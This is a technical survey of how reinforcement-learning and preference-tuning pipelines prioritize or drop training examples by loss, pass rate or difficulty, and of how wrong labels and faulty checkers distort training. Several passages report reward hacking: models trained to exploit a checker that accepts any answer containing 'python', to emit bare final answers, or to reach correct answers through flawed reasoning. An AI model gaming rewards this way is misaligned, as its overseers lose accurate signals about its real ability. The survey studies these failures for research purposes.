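A game-playing agent has no fixed dataset to hold examples out of. In *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) use the agent's target network as the reference. This is an older copy of the agent's value network, which many algorithms already keep for calculating targets. Their priority, called ReLo, is the loss under the current network minus the loss under the older copy, with negative values set to zero and a small constant added.

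One experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 2 in the far corner. A square near the middle gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, which averages zero. Prioritized replay kept sampling the random square and failed to solve the task with limited experience. Uniform replay and ReLo sampled the square much less and did better.

On standard benchmarks, ReLo also beat both uniform and ordinary prioritized replay on six of nine simulated robot tasks, and it beat prioritized replay in the combined score on 24 Atari games. The Atari agents trained for 1% of the usual number of frames, so that comparison covers only early learning.

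ReLo resembles RHO-LOSS less than its name suggests. If the agent has been learning a transition, the loss is lower now than under the older copy, so the score is negative and the transition gets the minimum priority. The score is positive when the loss has risen since the copy was made, so by its definition ReLo favors transitions that the agent has recently become worse at predicting. It still filters out steady noise, because a random reward produces a similar loss under both networks.

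### Two kinds of uncertainty

A more direct approach is to estimate how much of the error further learning could remove. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from insufficient knowledge, and training on more data, or more varied data, can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data itself, which remains however long the model trains.

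Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, whose replay method learned faster in a maze with random rewards, divide the agent's average squared error into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the error that the best possible predictor would still make. Epistemic uncertainty is the rest, which equals the squared distance between the agent's estimate and the true average.

Suppose an agent values each of two gambles at 3, when each is worth 1 on average. One pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The other pays 0 or 2 with equal probability.

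| Gamble | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Average squared error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0.18 |
| 0 or 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |

The agent is equally wrong about both, but squared error gives the noisy gamble 2.6 times the priority. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead use information gain, which depends on the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. For normally distributed values, one new observation provides

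½ log(1 + epistemic / aleatoric)

Used as an approximation here, that formula gives the less noisy gamble over four times the priority of the noisier one. The less noisy gamble is the better one to replay because one more result from it gives more information about its true average.

Agents have to estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts a distribution of possible returns. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of their averaged distribution indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Because the networks can agree and still be wrong, the method also includes the distance between their predictions and the target. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* notes that such estimates often require several networks or several passes through one, which adds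 computation.

The usual priority for prompts, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, doesn't separate the two kinds. A checker that marked answers by tossing a coin would give every prompt a pass rate of 0.5 and so the maximum priority of 0.25, and training would not lower it.

### Wrong answer keys in RLVR

In supervised learning, every wrong label affects the model, but in RLVR a wrong label matters only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. An inactive label makes every rollout fail, so the group produces no update, while an active label rewards rollouts that give the wrong answer.

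The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely to output. Active labels were wrong answers that the model had just given, which replaced the correct answers during training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training. The repair columns refer to a correction method described below.

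| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with repair | Active | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every noise rate, but on the mathematics tests the difference was under 2 points from 30% to 70% noise. It was much larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, where the average at 50% noise was 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones. At 90% active noise, the model scored lower on both sets of tests than it had before training.

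When half the labels are inactive, half of the 800 problems are useless. Using 4,000 problems at the same noise rate raised the mathematics average from 36.1 to 40.5.

The active labels in this experiment are close to a worst case, since the researchers chose them to match the model's current mistakes. In a real answer key, only some errors would match them. Even labels taken from a model's own wrong answers don't always cause a collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes an experiment in which training entirely on such labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points, though 16.4% of those supposedly wrong labels turned out to be correct.

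### How priority treats a wrong answer key

Yang and colleagues did not prioritize prompts by pass rate, so the effect has to be derived. Suppose an answer key is wrong and 40% of the model's answers match it. The measured pass rate p is then 0.4, and the priority p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. If the model never gives the key's answer, the priority is 0. Selection by p(1 − p) therefore removes wrong labels that the model never matches, which only waste compute, and favours those it sometimes matches, which reinforce its mistakes.

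The problem gets worse as the model gets better at the other prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts have a wrong label that matches 40% of the model's answers, and the model solves the rest 95% of the time. A correctly labeled prompt has a priority of 0.0475. If prompts are sampled in proportion to priority, the mislabeled 5% make up 21% of the training. The priority of mislabeled prompts falls only when the model almost always or almost never gives the labeled answer.

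A common remedy for wrong labels in supervised learning is to train only on low-loss examples, because wrong labels tend to have high losses. In RLVR with 50% active noise, Yang and colleagues found that this lowered the mathematics average from 35.5 to 18.1, while random selection gave 34.8. They explain that a low loss in RLVR often means that all the rollouts in a group got the same reward, so the model can learn little from them.

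### Repairing labels

Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to correct the labels during training. It relies on the model's most common answer, which became more accurate early in their runs even on mislabeled problems, because what the model learned from correctly labeled problems carried over. The model's rollouts therefore often included the true answer.

Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the most common answer to each problem on every pass through the data. After an initial period, it replaces the label with that answer if two conditions hold:

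- The answer's share of the rollouts has been rising.
- It is the same answer that has most often been the most common one in earlier passes.

With 50% active noise, over 90% of the replacement answers were correct. The most common answer's accuracy on the training problems leveled off at around 60% before repair began, then rose above 80%. Removing either condition made label selection about 20% less accurate.

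Repair improved the average mathematics score at every noise rate, though by only 0.4 points with 10% inactive noise. It can't correct a model that starts out wrong, and the supporting proof assumes that the correct answer is initially more likely than the wrong label. A shared misconception that grows more common during training would meet both conditions for repair, so the method would replace a correct label with the misconception. This seems most likely on hard problems.

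### When the checker is wrong

Even when the answer key is right, a checker can misjudge an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On general science questions, the same kind of checker rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Language models used as checkers accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500.

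Suppose a checker accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of right ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns FP on average and a right one earns 1 − FN. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update shrinks by this factor and keeps its direction as long as J is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by adding random errors to the unit tests that graded a 3-billion-parameter model's Python programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learned when J was positive, didn't learn when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. The model scored 20.8 without errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

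Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random. Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the normal improvement. With 30% reversed, the figures were 61% and 83%, measured partway through training on a different set of questions.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not always cancel the shrinkage exactly, although Hou argues that it does. The noisy rewards are still zeros and ones, so at a pass rate of 0.5 their standard deviation is 0.5 with or without reversed verdicts, and dividing by it does not offset the smaller signal. The optimizer, which rescales updates, could still make up for much of the shrinkage.

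Tolerance of reversed rewards also varies with the model and the pattern of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. They also report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found little harm from reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups, but a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points from reversing 10% of individual verdicts.

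Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. When Hou rewarded correct formatting alone, the two runs kept only 30% and 16% of the normal improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers.

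### Solved prompts that never look solved

False rejections also interfere with prompt selection, even when they are random. Hou and *Rate or Fate?* did not prioritize prompts by pass rate, so the following figures are derivations. Suppose the model always solves a problem but the checker rejects 10% of correct answers. The measured pass rate stays at 0.9, so the priority stays at 0.09 and never falls to 0. If the errors are independent, 57% of groups of eight answers (1 − 0.9⁸) contain at least one false rejection.

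If the checker rejects correct answers at random, these groups add noise without favoring any answer on average, but if it rejects a particular notation, they steadily train the model to avoid that notation.

Real checker errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight, although prompt difficulty may explain part of it. Under a beta-binomial model, a standard way to model correlated errors, the same 10% average would then produce at least one false failure in about 23% of groups. False failures would affect fewer prompts than if errors were independent, but would occur more often on each affected prompt.

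Verdicts reversed in both directions also raise the priority of prompts the model can never solve. If a checker reverses a share ε of its verdicts at random, the measured priority becomes

ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p)

At ε = 0.1, every prompt has a priority of at least 0.09, and the maximum is still 0.25. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so a trainer who has accurate pass rates and takes only the highest priorities would choose the same prompts as before. Sampling in proportion to priority wastes more training. If 80% of prompts are always or never solved and the rest have a pass rate of 0.5, 59% of the training goes to the prompts that are always or never solved, compared with none if the checker were perfect.

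Discarding unanimous groups doesn't help, because a false failure makes a unanimous group look mixed. An upper limit on the group's average reward works better. The limit of 0.8 in *Rufus-Air* would discard any group of eight with only one failure. With independent errors at a 10% rate, that would cut the share of solved groups that reach training from 57% to 19%, but it would also discard every group in which the model made one real mistake.

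## Are the hardest prompts unlearnable?

A prompt can keep a low pass rate even when its answer key and checker are both correct. If the model never solves it, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce. But some prompts occasionally produce a correct rollout, and the model still barely improves on them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, call these prompts unlearnable. They are a problem for selection by pass rate, because a prompt solved once in eight attempts looks worth training on.

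### Rewarded but barely learned

Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as hard if the model solved it less than 10% of the time before training. They called a hard prompt unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts at the end, when accuracy on held-out problems had stopped rising. Because the cutoff is arbitrary, they trained each model three times and kept only the prompts that met the definition every time.

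All the prompts were mathematics problems. MATH is a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and DeepScaleR is a collection of 40,000 problems. The percentages are shares of the hard prompts.

| Model | Training data | Unlearnable | Learnable | No success in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
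| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The definition depends on the final pass rate, not on how much it rises, so a prompt whose pass rate rose from 1% to 9% would count as unlearnable.

A shortage of correct rollouts doesn't seem to fully explain why these prompts are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues generated 32 rollouts per prompt and trained on exactly one correct and seven wrong ones for every prompt, replaying a stored success when none of the 32 was correct. This slowed progress on the learnable prompts, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind. Training on the unlearnable prompts alone, with groups of 64 rollouts, barely raised their reward. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-7B didn't work either, although the same training improved the model on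 other prompts.

GRPO's safeguards don't seem to block learning from rare successes. GRPO normally limits how much one update can change a token's probability (clipping), and often adds a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Neither loosening the clipping nor removing the penalty made a difference. Correct solutions to unlearnable prompts were also no less probable under the starting model than correct solutions to other prompts.

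Practice on related problems failed too. GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable one and also broke it into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems well but improved little on the original problems. Training on the other prompts first and then adding the unlearnable ones didn't help either. In longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable prompts jumped, but accuracy on held-out problems fell at the same time, which looks more like memorization than learning.

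### Gradients and lucky answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems badly, so what it learns elsewhere doesn't carry over. For part of their evidence, they sampled 1,000 rollouts per prompt from the starting model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. They then compared these averages across prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Gradients from unlearnable prompts were less similar to those from the rest of the data than gradients from learnable or easy prompts were.

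Even nearly identical problems could have quite different gradients. One unlearnable problem is to find the positive integer x for which x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². Its gradient similarity to five variants was only 0.30, though most of them changed little more than the number and the variable name.

Gradient similarity on hard problems was higher in two versions of a Llama model that had gone through mid-training, an extra stage of training on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning. The comparison measured only gradients, so it doesn't show whether mid-training makes unlearnable prompts learnable.

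The other evidence comes from GPT-5-mini's grades of the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers. The grades were lower on unlearnable prompts than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4, so the volume is 32. In one rollout, the model instead described a square with corners at negative coordinates, gave it an area of 256, and multiplied by 1/8 without justification. The checker accepted the resulting answer of 32.

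According to *FAPO* (2025), 20% to 40% of correct rollouts from various models contain flawed reasoning, and the share stayed near 30% during training even as accuracy rose. These flaws were most common on problems the model rarely solved. When a larger model flagged the flawed solutions and the trainer treated them as wrong, scores on AIME 2024 improved. Similarly, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that grading the reasoning as well as the answer cut unexplained jumps to the right answer by 71%, from 175 to 50.

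GRPO reinforces a correct solution most strongly when it is the only one in its group. If the model reached that solution through a lucky mistake, it learns a method that works only on that problem. This could explain part of the slow learning, but probably not all of it, because fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions should then have helped more. However, those solutions may also have contained flaws, since the researchers selected them by final answer.

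### What the reanalysis changed

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five more times on 1,023 MATH problems and tracked its average reward on the prompt groups that Chen and colleagues had published. Over 100 training steps, the reward rose by 0.38 on easy prompts, 0.112 on learnable ones and 0.042 on unlearnable ones (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.059). The model therefore improved on the supposedly unlearnable prompts, at a little over a third of the rate for learnable ones.

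The labels came from the earlier runs and the rates from new ones, so the difference isn't just a result of labeling and measuring prompts on the same runs. The exact rates may not carry over to the original setup, because the new runs cut responses off at 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120, which affects hard problems most.

The list of unlearnable prompts was less robust. Chakma and colleagues had one fixed model attempt every prompt 128 times and found 292 with a pass rate of 10% or less. When they applied the original rule to these prompts across their five training runs, it classified 74 as unlearnable. Changing one step of the rule raised the count to 228, and using any single run gave between 145 and 150.

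This step removes prompts that the model never solved. The original rule drops a prompt if the model fails every attempt in any one run, and the alternative drops it only if the model fails every attempt in all runs. Suppose a model solves a prompt 2% of the time and attempts it 64 times per run. It has a 27% chance of failing every attempt in a given run, but an 80% chance of doing so in at least one of five runs. Adding runs therefore shrinks the list instead of making it more accurate. Chen and colleagues used three runs, so the effect on their list should be smaller. "Never solved" is also a weak label, because the model later solved 116 of the 218 prompts that the rule removed for this reason at least once in 128 attempts.

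Much of the instability in the list of hard prompts comes from testing rather than training. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two lists as the number of prompts on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 100 prompts with an agreement of 0.63 share about 77 prompts. When they tested the same model twice, with 32 attempts per prompt each time, agreement was 0.80. Between separately trained models, it was 0.75.

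They also built a statistical model to predict agreement from the number of attempts, and finalized its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data.

| Attempts per prompt | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

The last two rows are projections beyond the range of the data, and the predictions at 40 and 64 attempts were slightly too low. The numbers also depend on how many prompts have pass rates close to the cutoff, so another model or dataset would need a different number of attempts.

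The evidence from gradients weakened too. Hard prompts produce fewer correct rollouts, so their average gradients are noisier, and noise makes two gradients look less alike. Suppose two prompts have identical true gradients and the noise in one rollout's gradient has ten times the squared length of the signal. The measured similarity would be about 0.62 with 16 correct rollouts per prompt and about 0.86 with 64.

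In Chakma and colleagues' comparison, unlearnable and easy prompts typically had about those numbers of correct rollouts. Easy prompts had gradients 2.33 times as similar to one another as unlearnable prompts did. With 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54 (1.26 to 1.88). Only 28 of 71 unlearnable prompts had enough correct rollouts for this test, and they were the easier ones, so 1.54 may not hold for the whole group. The original study started from 1,000 rollouts per prompt instead of 200, which should have made its gradients less noisy.

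Unlearnable prompts also contributed to fewer updates, because more of their groups were unanimous. They averaged 2.14 useful steps per run, versus 3.13 for learnable prompts. But 22% of them had at least as many useful steps as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. Chakma and colleagues didn't save the responses from training, so they couldn't check whether the rewarded answers came from faulty reasoning.

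In the reanalysis, models still learn the hardest prompts slowly, and a smaller gap in gradient similarity remains. The cause is unknown. The evidence no longer supports calling these prompts unlearnable or relying on the published list to identify them.

### When the hardest examples helped most

Other researchers have found hard prompts to be the most useful. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should pay to label. They ranked prompts by how often the starting model solved them in 5 or 10 attempts, then trained on the easiest, middle, hardest or a random tenth. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and tracking objects as people swap them. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points.

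| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

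The hardest tenth of prompts gave the best results every time, though on GSM8K its lead over a random tenth was only 1 to 5 points. The swapped-objects results rest on very little data, since a tenth of that training set is 12 prompts. Pikus and colleagues also report better results on a harder competition, AIME 2025, but the test had 15 questions and the gain was one more question solved.

The result is hard to use for deciding how to spend a labeling budget, because a developer would need to label the prompts first to measure the model's success rate on them.

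*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. It defines a problem as hard if the starting model fails all eight attempts, easy if all eight succeed, and medium otherwise. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after training on different parts of MATH.

| Model | Before training | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
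|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training on hard problems alone gave scores 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points lower than training on the full set. Training on medium problems beat the full set by at most 1 point, which is a small difference for benchmarks that include a 30-question test.

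Individual hard problems had very different effects. In one experiment, the 1.5B model trained on a single problem per run, starting from 64.0% on MATH-500. Of ten hard problems, three never produced a reward and barely changed the score. Four raised it, to between 66.2% and 71.4%, and three lowered it, in one case to 48.0%. The most helpful problem already had an average reward of 0.43 at the start of its run, so it was probably mislabeled as hard because the model happened to fail it eight times in a row.

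Training on the harmful problems often rewarded bad habits. On one geometry problem, the model received a reward for writing only the final answer. After 58 training steps on that problem, its average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%. Another had a wrong answer key, which gave the cost of one day's pills when the question asked for the cost of 14 days.

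*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also shows that hard problems can become useful when rewritten. Each rewritten problem includes the original answer and asks for one of the numbers in the original question. Training on these gave an average score of 36.9, about 5 points higher than training on the originals.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "hard". Pikus and colleagues used the hardest tenth of each pool, and their models could solve many of those prompts some of the time. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth gave mixed rewards on 30% to 40% of training steps for the Qwen and Phi models. Counting a competition mathematics prompt as hard only when a model fails all eight attempts is a much stricter standard.

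Some of the hard prompts may not have been difficult problems. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it must have started at 61% or lower on grade-school problems, whereas the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% without fine-tuning in the experiments on corrupted solutions described earlier. Many of the early failures could have come from answer formatting or cut-off responses, which training can fix quickly.

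The experiment also gave every subset the same number of training steps, one prompt at a time. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, only 3.7% of steps on easy prompts had mixed rewards, compared with 34.1% on hard ones. The hard subset therefore provided about nine times as many useful updates. It would lose much of that advantage if the trainer replaced groups whose rewards were all the same with new ones, as Chen and colleagues did.

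The model's starting ability matters as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker on GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth of prompts beat training on the easiest tenth by only 4 points. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a 1.5B model did better on MATH problems of difficulty level 4 after training only on levels 1 to 3 (29.0%) than after training on all five levels (24.9%). Training on a random subset of the same size did worse than either, so the benefit didn't come from using less data.

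The best difficulty may also change during training. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports that easier prompts help more at first and harder ones help more once progress has slowed. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium to moderately harder prompts improved results across three random seeds, but moving to even harder ones made results worse. Together, these results favor prompts slightly harder than those the model solves reliably. For a strong model on an easy dataset, those may well be the hardest tenth.

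### Ranking prompts on eight rollouts

Eight failed rollouts give a scheduler little information about a prompt. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% fails all eight 43% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 20% does so 17% of the time. With a cutoff of 10%, a scheduler using eight rollouts can label a prompt hard only if all of them fail, because a single success gives a measured pass rate of 12.5%.

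Combining results from several visits helps if the scheduler adds up the successes instead of labeling the prompt separately on each visit. Agreement between repeated tests was 0.88 when Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 attempts into one estimate, but 0.79 when they split the attempts into four blocks and required every block to label the prompt hard. However, a scheduler using groups of eight would need about 30 visits to collect 242 attempts, and the model would change in the meantime. *DARE* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating difficulty, finds that estimation errors grow as training progresses.

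It is even harder to tell whether the model is improving on a single prompt. Suppose its pass rate rises from 5% to 9.2%, about the average gain on unlearnable prompts over 100 steps. Detecting that rise at two standard errors would take roughly 300 rollouts before and 300 after. Averaging over forty similar prompts, with eight rollouts each before and after, would give about the same precision, so a trainer could more realistically decide whether to keep practicing a type of problem than whether to keep a particular prompt.

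Noisy rankings don't necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of removing hard prompts. One discarded 5% of the usable training signal and the other 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy, although the experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size. Eight rollouts may be enough to choose the next batch, since a mistake there does little harm and the scheduler can correct it later, but they are not enough to justify removing a prompt permanently.

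## Do high-error examples distort values or weaken safety?

Many of the examples that turn a model into an assistant record which of two replies somebody preferred. They have no right answer, unlike a mathematics problem, which has one even when the answer key is wrong. A model can have a high error on a preference example because people disagree, so selecting or dropping examples by error can change whose preferences the model learns. High-error examples can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless.

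### Difficult preference pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preference pairs with the highest error help or hurt DPO. To measure each pair's difficulty with a model that hadn't trained on it, they split each dataset into random halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its DPO loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged each pair's three scores.

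The ranking is fairly stable. In a separate test, the researchers tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 training runs on four models and recorded the step after which the model reliably gave the better response a higher reward. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time. For each model, the average step at which it learned a pair correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the pair's average held-out loss.

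The main experiment trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs, and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. The measure of success was the win rate, the share of 805 test prompts on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Models trained only on the easier pairs did about equally well with the pairs in random order or ordered from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

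Selective DPO applies this finding. It ranks the pairs by held-out loss, drops the hardest, and trains on the rest from easy to hard. For UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half. The table compares the results with those of ordinary DPO. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
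|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before DPO | 6.2% | 8.4% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | 4.6% | 6.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 48.8% |

Win rates improved a lot, but Mistral's score on GSM8K, a math test, fell to less than half of what ordinary DPO gave. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the filter had removed many of the mathematical examples and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't recognize. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. The other two models also scored lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.8 points for Gemma-2-9B.

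### What makes a pair difficult

A pair can be difficult because its label is wrong, because the judgment is subtle, or because people really do disagree about it.

To test for wrong labels, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and retrained Mistral. Performance still dropped, and they conclude that label errors are not the main cause. But a large minority of the labels could still be wrong. If a third of the hard pairs were mislabeled, swapping every pair would leave two thirds mislabeled, and if half were, the share would stay the same. Swapping only the labels that a reward model disagreed with raised Mistral's win rate on UltraFeedback from 12.5% to 13.1%.

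The very hardest pairs look mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase. The reply labeled as better adds the punctuation and then describes the Pacific coast at length, while the rejected reply gives only the punctuated phrase. In another, a babyish answer is labeled as better than a plain "Yes." In the easiest pairs, the rejected replies use that babyish style. Models trained on the rest of the data had learned to avoid it, so their loss was high when it was labeled as better.

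By contrast, pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where Mistral's performance began to decline, seemed to be labeled correctly, but the examples shown involved adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues argue that such pairs are beyond the model's ability. To support this, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data and found that the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for the 3B model to 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results. But the rise is hard to explain if the difficult pairs are mostly errors, unless larger models tolerate errors better.

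Neither dataset can show what happens when people disagree, because the ratings behind both came from language models (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*).

### Disagreement looks like error

The effect of real disagreement among labelers has to be derived. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer a brief answer to some type of question, 20% prefer a detailed one, and nothing in the prompt shows who is asking. A model trained to the optimum on half of the data would rank the brief answer higher with probability 0.8. On the other half, its loss would be −log 0.8 = 0.22 on pairs labeled by the majority and −log 0.2 = 1.61 on pairs labeled by the minority.

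A model that gave both options in a pair equal probability would have a loss of 0.69. The minority's pairs have a much higher loss than that, so a filter on held-out loss would remove them first. Reducible loss, which subtracts a held-out loss from the current one, would also give them a low score.

Sampling high-loss pairs more often has the opposite effect. The table shows the probability that the trained model would rank the brief answer higher, assuming no importance weights and training to the optimum.

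| Pairs used for training | Brief answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| All pairs, sampled uniformly | 80% |
| All pairs, sampled in proportion to their loss | 64% |
| Easiest half only | Rises toward 100% |

Uniform sampling reproduces the 80–20 split. Loss-prioritized sampling exaggerates the minority view, and Selective DPO removes it. Removing it would help if the 20% were mistakes, but not if they were sincere preferences.

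A higher win rate wouldn't reveal that a model had lost a minority's preferences. If most people prefer brief answers and the judge model scores those higher, a model that always gives brief answers will score better than one that sometimes gives detailed answers. The people who wanted detail would be worse off, but the average wouldn't show it. Detecting their loss would require a separate win rate for each group, preferably judged by members of that group. Methods that protect minority groups need similar information. Gao and colleagues did not measure win rates by group, so their results show that dropping difficult pairs can raise a judge model's scores, but not whose preferences the model lost.

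### When difficult pairs helped

Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult when the gap between its two responses' ratings is small. This is a different property from held-out loss. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs by held-out loss, the rating gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs largely overlapped.

Even so, small-gap pairs also did badly under DPO. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on separate sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with large, medium or small gaps, and the win rate fell as the gaps shrank. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training makes both responses less probable. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log probabilities. If the log probability of the better response falls by 1 and that of the worse one falls by 3, the loss goes down even though the model has become less likely to give the better answer. Displacement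 is more likely when the two responses are nearly the same, because making one less probable tends to make the other less probable too.

Their remedy, MixDPO, first trains on the easier pairs with DPO, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the better response from each of the 7,387 difficult pairs, those with a rating gap below 0.5. Pang and colleagues report that this beat DPO on three benchmarks scored by judge models, and that fine-tuning on the difficult pairs worked better than discarding them. These pairs therefore seem to contain something useful that DPO fails to extract.

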